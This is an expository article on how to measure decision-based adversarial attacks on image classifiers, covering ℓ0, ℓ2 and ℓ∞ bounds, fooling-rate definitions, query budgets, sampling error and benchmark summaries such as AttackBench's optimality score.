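# Measuring decision-based attacks on image classifiers: fooling rate under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds and small query budgets

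## Label-only attacks and the three ways to bound a change

A decision-based attack, or hard-label attack, alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it, using only the label the classifier returns for each submitted image. Researchers compare these attacks by their fooling rate, which is the share of attacked images that end up mislabeled while the size of the change and the number of submissions, or queries, stay under set limits. This rate depends on how one measures the size of a change, and the three common measures, ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, permit very different changes.

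A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has 150,528 entries, or coordinates. Papers in this field usually scale every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes one score per class from this list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the standard design, in which a last step called softmax makes the scores non-negative and makes them sum to one, so that they can be read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score. Classifiers for ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of these tests, choose among 1,000 classes.

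An adversarial example is an image that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small to notice could switch a network's prediction. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge give the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner, with full access to the model, made the ImageNet network Inception-v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

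### What the attacker can see

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute the gradient, which is how fast the model's error grows as each coordinate changes. One computation therefore gives a useful direction for changing all 150,528 coordinates at once.

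A score-based attacker has no gradient but sees the class scores for each query. Suppose a small change lowers the score for "tiger cat" from 0.81 to 0.78. The label stays the same, but the attacker learns that the change was in a good direction. Such attacks usually try to reduce the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines success as a negative margin.

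In the decision-based setting, the same query returns "tiger cat" both before and after the change, so the attacker learns almost nothing. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) write the attacker's objective as a function that equals −1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. This function is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the label changes, so there is no slope to follow. Dong and colleagues also list transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks it with white-box methods, and hopes the resulting image also fools the target.

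Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how an attack's success rate and query count change when less of the classifier's output is available. They attacked Inception-v3 and required one particular wrong label, with no coordinate changing by more than 0.05. With all class probabilities available, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624. With the top label alone, it succeeded on 90%, but the median rose to 2.7 million (on 100 images, against 1,000 for the other two settings). Much of that increase came from the method. Without a score, Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute by adding random noise to the image many times and measuring how often the classifier returned the target label, which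 took one query per noisy copy. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries.

Label-only attacks are worth studying, even though a label reveals little, because it is often all an outsider gets. Brendel and colleagues argue that deployed systems rarely show scores, and Ilyas and colleagues point to photo-tagging apps that show only labels. But a weak result for a label-only attack is poor evidence that the model is safe. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

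### Untargeted and targeted success

Here *f*(*x*) is the label the classifier gives to image *x*, *y* is the correct label, and *x′* is the altered image. An untargeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. A targeted attack succeeds only if *f*(*x′*) = *t*, where *t* is a wrong label fixed in advance. On ImageNet, any of 999 labels counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so under a given bound the best possible untargeted attack has a success rate at least as high as the best possible targeted attack.

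With few queries, untargeted attacks succeed far more often than targeted ones. Shukla and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, changing each coordinate by at most 0.3 and using at most 1,000 queries per image. The attack fooled the classifier on 90.35% of images when any wrong digit counted and on 26.23% when it had to be a specified one, even though there were only nine wrong digits.

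The two goals also differ in the starting image they require. An untargeted attack needs an image that the classifier labels wrongly, and random noise often works. A targeted attack needs an image that the classifier already assigns to class *t*. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted method, gives the attacker one or more correctly classified reference images of the target class. Fooling rates for the two goals should be reported in separate columns.

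### Three ways to measure a change

Let δ = *x′* − *x* be the change, one number per coordinate. The three measures are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

(Mathematicians object that ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double it. The attack literature calls it one anyway.)

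Changing a four-value image from (0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9) gives the change δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Its ℓ0 size is 2 because two values changed, its ℓ2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.4, the largest change to any single value. Raising the first three values of the original image by 0.25 and lowering the last by 0.25 also gives an ℓ2 size of 0.5, but the ℓ0 size is 4 and the ℓ∞ size is 0.25. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 would allow only the second change, while an ℓ0 bound of 2 would allow only the first.

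An ℓ0 bound limits how many values change, but each of those values can change to anything in the valid range. An ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change to any single value, so every value can change by up to that amount. An ℓ2 bound limits the total size of the change, which the attacker can spread over the whole image or concentrate in a few values.

ℓ0 has a trap in it, because papers count different things. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a software package of attacks, count every coordinate that differs. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. A budget of 1,505 coordinates, 1% of a 224 × 224 colour image, covers about 502 pixels if the attacker changes all three colours in each, or 1,505 pixels if only one. That is 1% of the pixels or 3%.

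### The usual bounds on one scale

On ImageNet, Shukla and colleagues used ℓ2 bounds of 5, 10 and 20 and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, all for values in [0, 1]. The easiest way to compare these bounds is to convert each to an ℓ2 size and divide by the square root of the number of coordinates, which gives the root-mean-square change per coordinate. For 150,528 coordinates, that square root is about 388.

| Bound on a 224 × 224 × 3 image | Coordinates that may change | Largest change to one coordinate | Largest ℓ2 size | Root-mean-square change at that size |
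|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 ≤ 5 | 150,528 | 1 | 5 | 0.013 |
| ℓ2 ≤ 10 | 150,528 | 1 | 10 | 0.026 |
| ℓ2 ≤ 20 | 150,528 | 1 | 20 | 0.052 |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 0.05 | 150,528 | 0.05 | 19.4 | 0.050 |
| ℓ0 ≤ 1% of coordinates | 1,505 | 1 | 38.8 | 0.100 |

The ℓ∞ row comes from changing every coordinate by the full 0.05, which gives 0.05 × 388 = 19.4. The ℓ0 row comes from changing 1,505 coordinates by 1, which gives √1,505 ≈ 38.8. This is an upper limit, because only a value already at 0 or 1 can change by 1. A value of 0.5 can change by at most 0.5, so the limit for a uniformly mid-grey image would be 19.4.

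An ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 19.4, which is almost four times the tightest of the three ℓ2 bounds and just under the loosest, 20. Every change that meets the ℓ∞ bound therefore also meets the loosest ℓ2 bound. The reverse is false, because an ℓ2 bound of 20 lets an attacker change 400 coordinates from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ bound rules out.

Similar fooling rates under different norms do not mean that an attack is equally strong under both. Shukla and colleagues tested their untargeted attack on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, with 1,000 queries. It reached 66.67% under ℓ2 ≤ 20 and 67.48% under ℓ∞ ≤ 0.05. This ℓ2 bound admits every change the ℓ∞ bound does and many more, so a perfect search would do at least as well under ℓ2. The measured rates were close because they also depend on how well the search suits the bound. The attack built its changes from smooth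 low-frequency waves for ℓ2 and from coarse blocks of colour for ℓ∞. When the researchers used the blocks under the same ℓ2 bound, the rate fell by about seven points to 59.54%.

How the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds compare also depends on image size. Some ImageNet classifiers take images of 299 × 299 pixels, which have 268,203 coordinates. At that size, an ℓ2 bound of 20 allows a root-mean-square change of 0.039. A change within ℓ∞ ≤ 0.05 can have an ℓ2 size of up to 25.9, so the ℓ∞ bound no longer fits inside the ℓ2 bound.

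Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack on a defence should stay within the norm and size that the defence is claimed to withstand. If a defence is claimed to be safe up to an ℓ2 size of 1.5, an adversarial example with a small ℓ∞ size may be well worth knowing about, but it does not by itself refute that claim. They also concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test. None of the three norms matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

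### Two forms of the problem

A bounded attack fixes the allowance ε in advance and looks for any misclassified image inside it:

$$\text{find } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta) \neq y .$$

The set of images within ε of the original is called a ball, whatever its actual shape (for ℓ∞ it is a cube). The attack can stop at the first wrong label. A distance-minimising attack has no ε. It looks for the smallest change that misclassifies:

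$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \text{ subject to } f(x+\delta) \neq y .$$

*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of white-box attacks, calls the two forms FixedBudget and MinNorm. For a targeted attack, *f*(*x* + δ) = *t* replaces the inequality in both.

Most well-known label-only methods minimise distance, and Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) define all decision-based attacks that way in *BlackboxBench*, a large comparison of black-box attacks. That definition is too narrow, because Shukla and colleagues' attack works inside a fixed ball. Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues (2021) state the minimum-distance problem in *LSDAT*, but their algorithm trims each candidate to a fixed ball and stops at the first wrong label, which makes it a bounded attack in practice. The distance-minimising form is still in use, for instance in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

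One can score distance-minimising and bounded attacks on the same test. For a distance-minimising attack, Dong and colleagues count the images whose final change is smaller than ε. Repeating the count for many values of ε gives a curve from a single run of the attack. For a bounded attack, they search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds.

A fair comparison must account for where each attack starts. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first label-only method to work on ImageNet-sized networks. It starts from random noise that the classifier already labels wrongly, then takes random steps that bring the image closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Noise drawn uniformly from [0, 1] lies at a typical ℓ2 distance of 112 or more from any 224 × 224 colour image. The attack therefore has a misclassified image from the start, but it counts as a failure under ℓ2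 ≤ 5 until it has cut this distance by a factor of more than twenty.

Given enough queries, the Boundary Attack gets much closer than that. Against ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues report a median squared distance of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per coordinate. If pixel values are scaled to [0, 1], as in the Foolbox package they used, that is an ℓ2 size of about 0.12, roughly one-fortieth of the tightest bound in the table. Yet when Shukla and colleagues gave the attack 1,000 queries against the same architecture, it succeeded on only 8.52% of images at ℓ2 ≤ 5. Misclassified images are evidently common well within that bound, but 1,000 queries were usually too few for the attack to reach them.

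One reason evaluators care about small budgets is that the cap on queries can decide the result. There are also practical reasons. Each query involves sending the model an input and observing its output, which takes time and often money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image classifier that in 2018 charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond a free allowance, so an attack of 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500. Esmaeili and colleagues add that sending a large number of queries may expose the attacker. Some queries may also be worse for the attacker than others, though Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) observe in *Rewriting the Budget* that most methods treat them all as equal. Papers before 2021 typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries per image, and Shukla and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with fewer than 1,000.

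## What the fooling rate counts

The term "fooling rate" comes from work on a different kind of attack, in which the attacker adds one fixed change to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern *v* that would make a classifier change its label on most photographs. They measured success by the share of images whose label changed:

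$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+v) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The fooling rate ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks on 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with no coordinate changing by more than 10 on a 0 to 255 scale (about 0.04 on a 0 to 1 scale). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called this measure both "fooling ratio" and "fooling rate", and a survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), adopted both terms.

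This formula does not use the correct label. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", and adding the pattern changes the label to "cat". The image counts as fooled, even though the classifier is now right. If the label had stayed "dog", the image would not have counted, even though the classifier would have been wrong both times.

Label-only attack papers usually avoid this oddity by attacking only images that the classifier gets right to begin with. Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Rank and Sparse Decomposition for Low-Query Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, the journal version of *LSDAT*, collected a set *D* of correctly classified images and divided the number that the attack got misclassified by the size of *D*. For an image in *D*, a changed label and a wrong label are the same event. With the norm bound ε and the query budget *Q* written in, the definition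 is

$$\mathrm{FR}(\varepsilon, Q) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{image } i \text{ misclassified within } \varepsilon \text{ and } Q \text{ queries}\right]$$

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a label-only attack under an ℓ∞ bound. It uses "attack success rate" and "fooling rate" as synonyms and counts an attack as failed if it exceeds either the ℓ∞ bound or the query budget.

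The older rate described one pattern, which needs no queries once someone has built it. The newer rate describes a search that starts over on each image, so the rate depends on how long the search may run and, for many methods, on random choices.

### Which images go in the denominator

"Attack success rate" does not always mean the same thing as FR. *AttackBench* computes it over the whole test set, including images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. It pairs this rate with robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when changes up to ε are allowed. Robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate, and at ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. These two equalities can both hold only if an image that is wrong from the start counts as a success at distance zero. If a classifier has 75% clean accuracy,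 every attack on it therefore has a 25% success rate before the first query.

An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. An evaluator draws 200 images, and the classifier labels 180 of them correctly. A label-only attack limited to 250 queries per image fools the classifier on 45 of those 180, using an average of 80 queries when it succeeds.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
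| Fooling rate over correctly classified images | 45 / 180 | 25% |
| Success rate with the 20 initial errors counted as fooled | (45 + 20) / 200 | 32.5% |
| Robust accuracy | (180 − 45) / 200 | 67.5% |
| Average queries over successes | given | 80 |
| Average queries over all 180 attacked images | (45 × 80 + 135 × 250) / 180 | 207.5 |

A careless evaluator could also divide the 45 successes by all 200 images and get 22.5%. Under the 2017 changed-label definition, the rate would be between 22.5% and 32.5%, depending on how many of the 20 initially misclassified images changed label.

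The figures are easy to convert when a paper gives the clean accuracy on the same images:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \mathrm{FR})$$

Here that is 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675. If two papers don't report clean accuracy, a reader cannot tell whether a 7.5-point gap between them comes from the attacks or from the denominators.

Dividing by the number of correctly classified images is better for comparing attacks on one classifier, because the classifier's own errors then don't count as successes for the attack. It works less well for comparing classifiers, because each one labels different images correctly and so has its own *D*, and a weak classifier's *D* may contain mostly easy images. An evaluator can fix this by keeping only images that all the classifiers label correctly, but the resulting sample leans towards easy images.

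### Averaging over successes only

Esmaeili and colleagues average the number of queries over successful attacks, a common choice that is misleading when fooling rates differ. Suppose a second attack in the invented example fools the classifier on the same 45 images with the same 80 queries each, and on 20 harder images with 200 queries each. Its fooling rate is 65 / 180, or 36.1%. The second attack does as well as the first or better on every image, but its average over successes looks worse, at 116.9 queries compared with 80. Over all 180 images, its average is 201.9 queries, slightly better than the first attack's 207.5.

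An attack can therefore lower its average by giving up on hard images. The average over all attacked images avoids this problem because each failure counts as the full query budget, but it depends heavily on the size of that budget. If the budget in the example rose to 1,000 and the first attack succeeded on no more images, its average over all images would rise from 207.5 to 770.

An experiment by Esmaeili and colleagues shows how much an average query count can leave out when it covers only successful attacks. They gave their attack up to 100 starting images per target and two queries for each, so a failure used 200 queries. The attack succeeded on 384 of 500 images. Five starting images accounted for 86.7% of the successes, at an average of 7.11 queries. The 116 failures used 23,200 queries, which alone is 46.4 queries per image when averaged over all 500.

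### Turning distances into a fooling rate

A distance-minimising attack has no fooling rate until an evaluator sets a bound. The evaluator records *d*ᵢ(*Q*), the smallest distance at which the attack has found a misclassified version of image *i* in its first *Q* queries. If it has found none, the distance is infinite. The fooling rate is then the share of images whose recorded distance is at most ε:

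$$\mathrm{FR}(\varepsilon, Q) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[d_i(Q) \le \varepsilon\right]$$

Here are invented ℓ2 distances for four images.

| Image | Best distance after 250 queries | Best distance after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 18.0 |

At ε = 5, the fooling rate is 25% after 250 queries and 50% after 1,000. At ε = 10, it is 50% after 250 queries and 75% after 1,000. A single run gives the rate for every ε and every query budget up to the run's length. Raising either limit never lowers the rate.

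A fair conversion depends on three details. The evaluator must keep the best distance so far, because the last image tried may have a larger one. *AttackBench* does this, whereas many existing implementations return the last distance. The distance must also be in the same norm as the bound. Measuring the output of an ℓ2-minimising attack in ℓ∞ gives a valid rate, but the attack was not designed to minimise the ℓ∞ distance. Finally, the query count for a success should stop at the query where *d*ᵢ first fell to ε or below. A distance-minimising attack keeps running after that point, so counting the whole run would make it look slower than it was.

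Wang and colleagues build this stopping rule into the attack. *ADBA* starts from a shift of 1 in every coordinate, large enough to erase the image, and searches for directions in which a smaller shift still produces a wrong label. It stops with a success once the shift is no larger than ε, or with a failure if the queries run out first.

Finding the smallest ε at which a bounded attack succeeds requires running the attack repeatedly. *AttackBench* counts these runs toward the attack's budget. A label-only attack limited to a few hundred queries has few to use on this search, and it is simpler to run the attack separately at each bound of interest and report each rate.

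### 100% success without a bound

The four images in the table also show why a success rate needs a bound ε. Without one, the rate is 100% after both 250 and 1,000 queries, even though every distance falls by more than a third between the two.

Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, report a 100% success rate for DACES, their untargeted label-only attack. DACES draws a cloud of random candidate changes centred on the original image, tests some of them and uses the results to reshape the cloud. If all candidates still get the correct label at the start, the results give no information for reshaping it. DACES then multiplies the width of the cloud by a constant factor and draws again, repeating this until a candidate gets a wrong label. It starts making the change smaller only after that.

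Duwe and colleagues set no maximum distance, so they counted an attack as successful if it found any misclassified image within its 30,000 queries. Enough random noise makes any photograph unrecognisable, so a search that keeps increasing the noise will almost always succeed. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image, so it succeeds before taking a step. The 100% success rate therefore gives no information about the fooling rate at ℓ2 ≤ 5 or after 1,000 queries.

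The fooling rate with no distance bound is still a useful check that an attack works at all. Duwe and colleagues left out one version of a rival attack, CGBA, because it failed in most cases. *AttackBench* likewise records success at unlimited ε, where a rate below 100% suggests an error in applying the attack. But an unbounded rate of 100% does not show that an attack is stronger than one that reaches 60% at ε = 5. Duwe and colleagues use distances to compare attacks.

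### Sampling error

Any fooling rate comes from a sample of images, and another sample would give a slightly different rate. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of attacked images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The interval is widest at *p* = 0.5, where it is about ±3 percentage points for 1,000 images, ±4 for 500 and ±6 for 300. For the invented attack with 45 successes in 180, it runs from about 19% to 31%.

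Many papers use fewer images than that. The supplement to *Triangle Attack*, a 2022 paper on a label-only attack that performs well with few queries, attributes this to the amount of computation required. It lists the sample sizes used for several well-known methods: 50 images for QEBA, 100 for HopSkipJump, 200 for SurFree and 350 for GeoDA. At a fooling rate near one half, the margins of error for those sizes are about ±14, ±10, ±7 and ±5 percentage points, and halving the margin takes four times as many images.

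The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 200 images in a sample, as DACES does, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the true rate could be below 100%. An exact calculation gives a lower bound of 98.5%, the lowest true rate at which 200 successes in a row would still occur at least 5% of the time.

Running the attack several times with different random seeds is no substitute for testing more images. Duwe and colleagues averaged ten runs on the same 200 images, which reduces the effect of the attack's random choices, but those images may still have been unusually easy or hard to attack.

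These margins apply to one rate at a time. When two attacks run on the same images, comparing their separate intervals wastes information, because much of the uncertainty is about how hard the images are, and both attacks faced the same ones. A paired test uses this. Images on which both attacks succeed, or both fail, do not help to rank them. Let *b* be the number of images on which only the first attack succeeds and *c* the number on which only the second does. If the attacks are equally good, *b* and *c* should be about equal, and McNemar's test checks this with

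$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The choice of test matters in the *Triangle Attack* supplement, which compares the attack with SurFree against VGG-16 on 1,000 images, with 1,000 queries per image. At the tightest of three bounds, a root-mean-square change of 0.01 per coordinate, Triangle Attack succeeded on 39.7% of images and SurFree on 36.5%. If the two rates came from separate samples, the 3.2-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±4.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

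Both attacks ran on the same network and, presumably, on the same images, so *b* − *c* = 397 − 365 = 32. If the attacks disagreed on 100 images, split 66 to 34, then *z* = 3.2 and the difference is very unlikely to be luck. If they disagreed on 400, split 216 to 184, then *z* = 1.6 and the difference could be luck. The two published percentages fit either case. Authors could settle this by releasing a list of the images on which each attack succeeded, or by printing *b* and *c*.

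### Alternatives to a single rate

A fooling rate at one ε and one budget is a single point, and several other summaries are meant to cover more. The most common, the median distance, is also a single point because, as *AttackBench* notes, it is the ε at which half the attacks succeed.

If failures count as infinite distances, the median distance stays finite as long as the attack fails on fewer than half the images. A mean distance cannot include failures, and dropping them makes the attack look better than it is, just as averaging queries over only the successes does. But two attacks with the same median can have very different fooling rates at the bound of interest. Suppose one attack ends at distances of 9, 10 and 11 on three images and another at 1, 10 and 40. Both have a median of 10, but at ε = 5 the first has a fooling rate of zero and the second has a fooling rate of 33%.

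A curve of fooling rate against ε avoids that problem because it shows the rate at every bound, and even three points help. The same comparison on VGG-16 used root-mean-square changes of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, which are ℓ2 sizes of about 39, 19 and 4 for a 224 × 224 image. *Triangle Attack* reached 99.6%, 93.9% and 39.7% at these bounds, and SurFree reached 98.4%, 90.2% and 36.5%. At the loosest bound, both rates are so close to 100% that there is little difference between the attacks.

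Each curve holds for one query budget, so a reader interested in small budgets needs several. When two attacks' curves cross, neither attack is better overall. *AttackBench* criticises the curves of Dong and colleagues because readers must compare them by eye, and because curves start at different heights for classifiers with different clean accuracies. The second problem arises when the curves cover a full test set, and disappears when the evaluator attacks only correctly classified images.

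Duwe and colleagues instead summarize results across query counts, by plotting median distance against queries and reporting the area under the curve, where less is better. On ResNet-50, the better variant of DACES has an area of 107,729, far below Triangle Attack's 191,133, but Triangle Attack had the smaller median distance up to about 3,000 queries. That is only a tenth of the 30,000-query run, so someone with a budget of 1,000 queries who relied on the area would choose the wrong attack.

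*AttackBench* proposes a measure called optimality, which compares an attack with the best result that any attack in the benchmark achieved. For each image it takes the smallest distance found by any of them, and treats the collection of these distances as the work of one imaginary best attack. It then draws the curve of robust accuracy against ε for the real attack and for the imaginary one, and measures the areas *A* and *A*\* under the two curves. A smaller area means a stronger attack. With ρ for clean accuracy and ε₀ for the smallest ε at which the imaginary attack brings robust accuracy to zero, the score against one classifier is

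$$\text{local optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

The product ρε₀ is the area left by an attack that achieves nothing up to ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the best distance on every image scores 1. If ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 4, *A* = 1.8 and *A*\* = 1.2, the score is (3.6 − 1.8) / (3.6 − 1.2) = 0.75. *AttackBench* ranks attacks by global optimality, which is this score averaged over several classifiers.

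This measure reveals faults that a success rate without a bound would miss. *AttackBench* tested two implementations of APGD, a white-box attack, under an ℓ1 bound (the sum of the absolute changes) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. At unlimited ε, the original succeeded on 100% of images and a version in a software library called ART succeeded on 98.8%, but their global optimality was 90.9% and 25.6%, respectively. The ART version restarted from five random points where the original used one, and it used up its budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes before it could try smaller bounds.

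Optimality has weaknesses too. It is relative to the attacks in the pool, so adding a stronger attack can lower the scores of all the others. It also depends on the hardest image, which sets ε₀. Suppose the example above used 1,000 images and both attacks fooled the classifier on all of them by ε = 4. If the last image needed a distance of 40 instead, the area under each curve would grow by only 0.036, but ρε₀ would grow from 3.6 to 36, and the score would rise from 0.75 to 0.98. The score in *AttackBench* is meant to penalize attacks less on robust classifiers, but here one image in a thousand hides most of the difference between the attacks.

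A label-only attacker also could not use the imaginary best attack. Duwe and colleagues build a similar one from DACES and four other attacks, and find that its average ℓ2 distance on ImageNet is 1.44, or 2.26 without DACES. This is good evidence that DACES finds small changes the others miss. But getting the best of five attacks on an image requires running all five, which takes 150,000 queries at 30,000 each. *AttackBench* leaves black-box attacks to future work. A short table of fooling rates at a few stated bounds and budgets still shows most directly what a label-only attack with a small budget can do.

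## What a query budget counts, and why small budgets are hard

Two fooling rates at the same query budget are comparable only if both papers count every image sent to the classifier, whatever its purpose.

### Which queries to charge

A distance-minimising attack must start from a misclassified image. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, mix the photograph with random noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes, which takes one query per mixture. For a targeted attack, they start from a test photograph of the target class. This also takes a query, unless the attacker already knows how the classifier labels that photograph.

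Some attacks restart from a new image or direction when an attempt fails. Queries from failed attempts also count toward the budget, so five attempts of 200 queries each use 1,000 queries.

Many attacks also need to measure how far an image can move along a line before its label changes. They use binary search, querying the midpoint between a correctly labelled image and a misclassified one, keeping the half that contains the change, and repeating. Each halving takes one query. Wang and colleagues report that RayS, a label-only attack that looks for the direction with the nearest boundary, needs about ten queries per search to locate the boundary to within 0.001. Their own attack, ADBA, usually avoids measuring the distance. To find which of two directions has the nearer boundary, it tests both at the same distance and picks the one that gets a wrong label if the other doesn't. Otherwise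 it tries another distance. If each direction has an even chance of having crossed the boundary at the tested distance, exactly one gets a wrong label half the time. A comparison then takes two rounds of two queries on average, and Wang and colleagues measured very nearly four queries.

An attack must return an image that the classifier has actually mislabelled. A binary search that keeps the misclassified end of its interval meets this condition without an extra query. But if the attacker then rounds the image to the 256 levels per colour of an ordinary image file, the rounded image is a new one and needs another query. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *QEBA* when they attacked two commercial face-recognition services. They rounded every image before sending it and used the rounded changes in their calculations.

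Repeated queries of the same image also count towards the budget, which matters when a classifier gives random answers, as some defences make it do. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, made a classifier of handwritten digits return a random wrong answer to 5% of queries. The median distance reached by Chen and colleagues' attack then rose from 0.006 to 0.022, measured as root-mean-square change per coordinate. Sending every image three times and taking the majority label reduced it to 0.007 but took about three times as many queries.

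Computation on the attacker's own machine uses no queries. Tuning an attack's settings may well use some, and per-image counts don't include them. Shukla and colleagues tuned theirs on a separate small set of images, which is sound practice for an experiment, but a real attacker would need extra queries to do the same.

### Caps, averages and the usual ranges

A query cap is a limit the evaluator sets beforehand, whereas an average query count is measured afterward, usually over successes only. Shukla and colleagues' Bayes Attack fooled ResNet-50 on 66.67% of images at ℓ2 ≤ 20 with a cap of 1,000 queries, and its successes took 55 queries on average. A cap of 55 would not necessarily give the same rate.

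The average limits how many of the successes can have been slow. At most half of them took 110 queries or more, because that half alone would bring the average to 55. A cap of 110 would therefore have given a fooling rate of at least 33%. By the same reasoning, at most a tenth took 550 or more, so a cap of 550 would have given at least 60%. The same calculation works for any paper that reports a fooling rate and an average query count over successes.

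Budgets in the literature range from one query to tens of thousands, and what an attack can do changes along the way.

| Queries per image | What they allow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single guess, with no chance to improve it | LSDAT's single-query tests |
| Tens | A few dozen separate guesses, or one or two binary searches | Most successes of Bayes Attack |
| Hundreds | One to four rounds of estimating the boundary's direction | SurFree |
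| About 1,000 | About five such rounds | The cap for Bayes Attack |
| 10,000 or more | Dozens of rounds | Chen and colleagues' tests, with up to 25,000 |

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, lists SurFree at 500 queries or fewer, and the SurFree entry follows that figure.

The risk of exposure is a better reason to study small budgets than limits on request rates. Chen and colleagues cite Google's image service, which in 2019 allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about half a minute and 25,000 take about 14 minutes.

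### How HopSkipJump spends 1,000 queries

HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues' attack, minimises distance in rounds. The ℓ2 version works as follows.

1. Find a misclassified starting image by mixing in noise.
2. Run a binary search along the line from this image to the original, and stop at a misclassified image just past the decision boundary.
3. Send a batch of probes, which are copies of this image, each shifted by the same tiny length in a random direction. Add up the directions that gave a wrong label and subtract those that gave the correct one. The result is an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing into the misclassified region.
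4. Move along the estimated normal by *D*/√*t*, where *D* is the current distance from the original and *t* is the number of the round. If the new image gets the correct label, halve the move and try again.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 moves away from the boundary so that the next binary search runs along a new line to the original image. That line usually crosses the boundary at a point closer to the original.

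By default, HopSkipJump sends 100√*t* probes in round *t*. Its binary search stops when the interval has shrunk to *d*^(−3/2) of its starting length, where *d* is the number of coordinates. With 150,528 coordinates, that is about one part in 58 million, which takes 26 halvings.

| Round | Binary search | Probes | Checks of the move (at least) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 100 | 1 | 127 |
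| 2 | 26 | 141 | 1 | 295 |
| 3 | 26 | 173 | 1 | 495 |
| 4 | 26 | 200 | 1 | 722 |
| 5 | 26 | 223 | 1 | 972 |
| Final search | 26 | | | 998 |

A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about five rounds, or slightly fewer after counting the queries used to find the starting image. More than 80% of the queries are probes. Chen and colleagues' full budget of 25,000 queries allows about 49 rounds. That is 25 times the queries for only ten times the rounds, because later rounds use more probes.

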